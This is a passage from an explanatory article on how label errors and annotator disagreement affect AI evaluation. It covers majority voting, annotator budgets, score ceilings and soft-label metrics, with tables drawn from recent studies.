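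Wrong gold labels can also reverse a ranking. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a task in which a system chooses a word's meaning from a dictionary's list. It isn't text generation, but it allows a clean test, because the researchers kept each system's answers fixed and changed only the labels. In one passage, an old church stands among fields. The label for "fields" had been "open plain", and expert reviewers changed it to "enclosed farmland". These are some of the accuracies on the same 4,861 items:

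| System | Original labels | 2022 revision | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2% | 88.1% | 90.7% |

SANDWiCH fell from first to sixth of the 11 systems. Specialised systems seem to share some of the mistakes in the original labels, perhaps because they learned from older labelled texts with similar mistakes. Such a system has a high s in the formula, because its wrong answers tend to match the wrong labels.

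GPT-5.5 helped choose which labels the reviewers checked for the 2026 revision, so that revision could have favoured it. But professional lexicographers made the decisions, and GPT-5.5 was already well ahead under the 2022 revision, which it played no part in.

Labeling errors that depend on the individual output can reverse comparisons even when all the outputs come from one model. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared seven measures of a language model's confidence in its answers. They scored each measure by the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. With human labels for trivia answers by the model Qwen 7B, the best measure scored 0.82 and the worst 0.67. With labels from the automatic judges that agreed least with people, the same two measures averaged 0.71 and 0.96, respectively.

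A confidence measure can look better than it is when the judge's mistakes follow the same pattern as the measure. For example, if a judge wrongly rejects long answers and a measure gives long answers low confidence, the measure will seem to predict errors well. Judges that agreed closely with people distorted the comparison less, and the best measure kept an average rank of 1.5. Of 67 papers on this topic that Ilia and Aziz reviewed, 61 used automatic judges, but only 14 of those compared the judges with people.

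### What voting can repair

Majority voting reduces r and s when annotators make independent mistakes, but much less when they hold different views. The table shows how often a majority vote gives the wrong answer when each annotator errs 20% of the time, and how often it gives the minority view when the population is split 60 to 40.

| Annotators | Wrong majority, each errs 20% | Minority view wins, 60–40 split |
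|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% |
| 9 | 2% | 27% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 15% |
| 101 | practically never | 2% |

Taking the majority vote of five annotators removes most independent mistakes. But if 60% of annotators would choose one label and 40% the other, even a vote of 25 picks the less popular label about one time in seven. A large enough panel would settle which label is more popular, but it wouldn't show that the other is a mistake.

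On some items, even 100 people produce no clear winner. Choi's *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) analyses 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per pair. In one pair, the first sentence describes boats guided by experienced pilots, and the second says there is a lack of experienced pilots for these boats. Forty-eight people said the first sentence contradicts the second, 45 said it neither supports nor contradicts it, and seven said it supports it. Both sentences could well be true, since the boats may have experienced pilots even if such pilots are scarce.

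Choi tested whether grammatical features, such as negation and words like "most", predict where people will disagree. The features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement, so a team can't use them to find the items that need more annotators. ChaosNLI contains only sentence pairs on which a panel of five had already disagreed, so disagreement is probably less common in ordinary data.

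### More annotators or more outputs?

A team with a fixed budget can pay several people to label each output or use the money to label more outputs. The noise formula suggests an answer for a simple comparison. Suppose two systems have true accuracies of 95% and 90%, and each annotator independently mislabels 20% of outputs of either kind. These are the numbers needed to detect the difference at the same level and power as before:

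| Annotators per output | Observed scores | Outputs per system | Labels per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% and 74.0% | 3,220 | 3,220 |
| 3 | 85.6% and 81.7% | 1,360 | 4,090 |
| 5 | 89.8% and 85.4% | 870 | 4,350 |

When outputs cost little to produce, collecting one label per output is the cheapest way to find out which system is better. But the observed scores are much further from the true scores than they would be with several labels per output. A team that wants to report accuracy, or has only a few hundred test inputs, therefore has a good reason to pay for more annotators per output.

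Simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this for majority votes. The researchers based their simulated labels on real collections of human ratings. System A answered like the people in the collection, and system B's answers included some random noise. The table shows the smallest tested budget that reliably identified A as better, with the best number of annotators per item in brackets. The last column compares the systems by the share of people who chose each label instead of by the majority label.

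| Collection | Accuracy against the majority | Distance from the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels (1) | 1,000 labels (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels (1) | 500 labels (80) |
| Offensive texts, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 labels (2) | 1,000 labels (140) |

Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This advice applies to vote shares. For majority votes, they too recommend more items.

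The figures for vote shares need some caution because, with 120 annotators per item, 1,000 labels cover only about eight comments. This was enough in the simulation because system B's noise affected every item in the same way. Real systems may do well on most inputs and badly on a particular kind, which a test of eight comments could easily miss. On these three collections, the same simulations gave the narrowest confidence intervals for vote shares with only five to seven annotators per item, so the results don't support 120 as a general recommendation.

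These calculations also assume that labels for different items are independent, but one strict annotator can affect many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on the toxicity data, in which the same people had labelled each batch of 20 comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of labels needed for majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, and the number needed for some other measures doubled. Treating the labels as independent therefore makes differences between systems look more certain than they are. Giving each annotator fewer items would help, but more annotators would need training.

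### Ceilings

A perfect system scores 1 − r, so label errors limit how high a good system can score. *TamilEOT* (2026), a collection of Tamil phone recordings for detecting when a speaker has finished, estimated this limit from 197 clips checked by one person. The labels were right for 99.3% of the clips where two label sources agreed and 93.5% of the others, or 97.1% overall. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not yet the main obstacle. A score well above 97.1% would suggest that a model had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

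Disagreement among people also limits how accurate a system can be. If 80% of people would call an output correct, a system predicting a random person's label for it can be right at most 80% of the time. Two random people will agree on that output only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A system can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are.

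In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), people chose between two statements, and two judgements of the same pair agreed 75.2% of the time. A system called JEV agreed with 80.1% of the judgements, and no system could have agreed with more than 87.1%. That maximum is exact for the judgements collected, but the limit for predicting new people's choices is probably lower, because there were only 357 judgements for 140 pairs. A pair with only two judgements counts as unanimous if they happen to match, even though other people might have disagreed.

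*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines how much of a program's error in recognising emotions from text is unavoidable because people label the same text differently. Its main collection has about 3.4 annotators per text. If 80% of people would choose the same emotion for a text, three annotators will all agree about half the time, making the text look clear. Simple estimates therefore understate the unavoidable error. But some disagreements are slips, and counting them as real differences overstates it.

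Inoshita's estimates of the unavoidable share of the program's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method used for these two problems. The upper figure is impossible, since it would mean the program did better than the best possible system. Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. With three labels per text, a claim that a system has reached the human limit depends mainly on the choice of estimator.

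### Scoring with soft labels

One way to respect such differences is to compare a system's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) had models answer five questions about 300 TikTok posts. For the two questions with high agreement, they compared each model with the majority vote, using an F1 score that weights precision and recall equally. For the three that divided people, they used measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probability and the share of people who said "yes" (lower is better).

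| Model | About the Saxony election? (F1) | Intolerant? (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.31 |

The smaller Qwen model was far worse than the larger one at recognising posts about the election but came closer to people's votes on intolerance. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may be too confident on disputed questions. Alternatively, the smaller model may answer "no" too often, since it missed 44% of the posts about the election. That would give it a good Brier score on intolerance if most people found most posts tolerant. The larger model did slightly better on the other two disputed questions.

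The choice of measure also affects the result. MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026) describes a study of 14 training methods on six datasets, which found that scores based on Jensen–Shannon divergence can be misleadingly high. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this measure when response sets aren't available. Suppose people split 80–20 on every item and a system always predicts 50–50. One minus the divergence is 0.93, which looks excellent, but adding up the smaller of the two shares for each label gives an overlap of 0.70.

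The study recommends soft micro F1, which adapts the F1 score to partial labels. Practising lawyers compared the results of different training methods on real requests for legal help, and soft micro F1 ranked the methods much as the lawyers did. But the test used a single private dataset in which a request could have several labels, so the measure may not work as well on other data.

### When the decision must be yes or no

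Soft labels are a poor target when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision based on the result, such as whether to print a translation or show a chatbot's answer. Suppose 60% of careful annotators consider an answer incorrect, and the chatbot's operator wants to withhold any answer that is more likely than not to be judged incorrect. System X puts the probability at 45% and system Y at 95%. A soft score ranks X first because its squared error is smaller, 0.02 against 0.12, but X would let the answer through, while Y would withhold it as the operator wants.

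The confidence measures that Ilia and Aziz tested are meant to let a user accept answers above some level of confidence and reject the rest, so the evaluation has to establish whether each accepted answer was correct. Soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label, also count mistakes as opinions. After allowing for annotators' errors, Inoshita found that much of the disagreement about irony and offensive language was noise. A system that matched the vote shares perfectly would reproduce the annotators' mistakes along with their views.

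The votes can still help set the rule for a yes-or-no label. As with response sets, the share of annotators needed to reject an answer can depend on the stakes. Philippov and colleagues give each item one gold label because they think an audited benchmark needs a label its creators can defend. They also publish every reviewer's choice and reasons, so other researchers can apply a different rule to the same items.

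Some items have no defensible label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found benchmark questions with duplicate options, answers that depend on a convention, and pairs of almost equally good responses. Such items may be acceptable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but they are poor for ranking models, which are scored as if every label were correct. Removing them makes the ranking more reliable but narrows the range of cases it covers. In SHROOM, for example, dropping the items on which annotators split 3–2 would remove most of the cases that people found hard.
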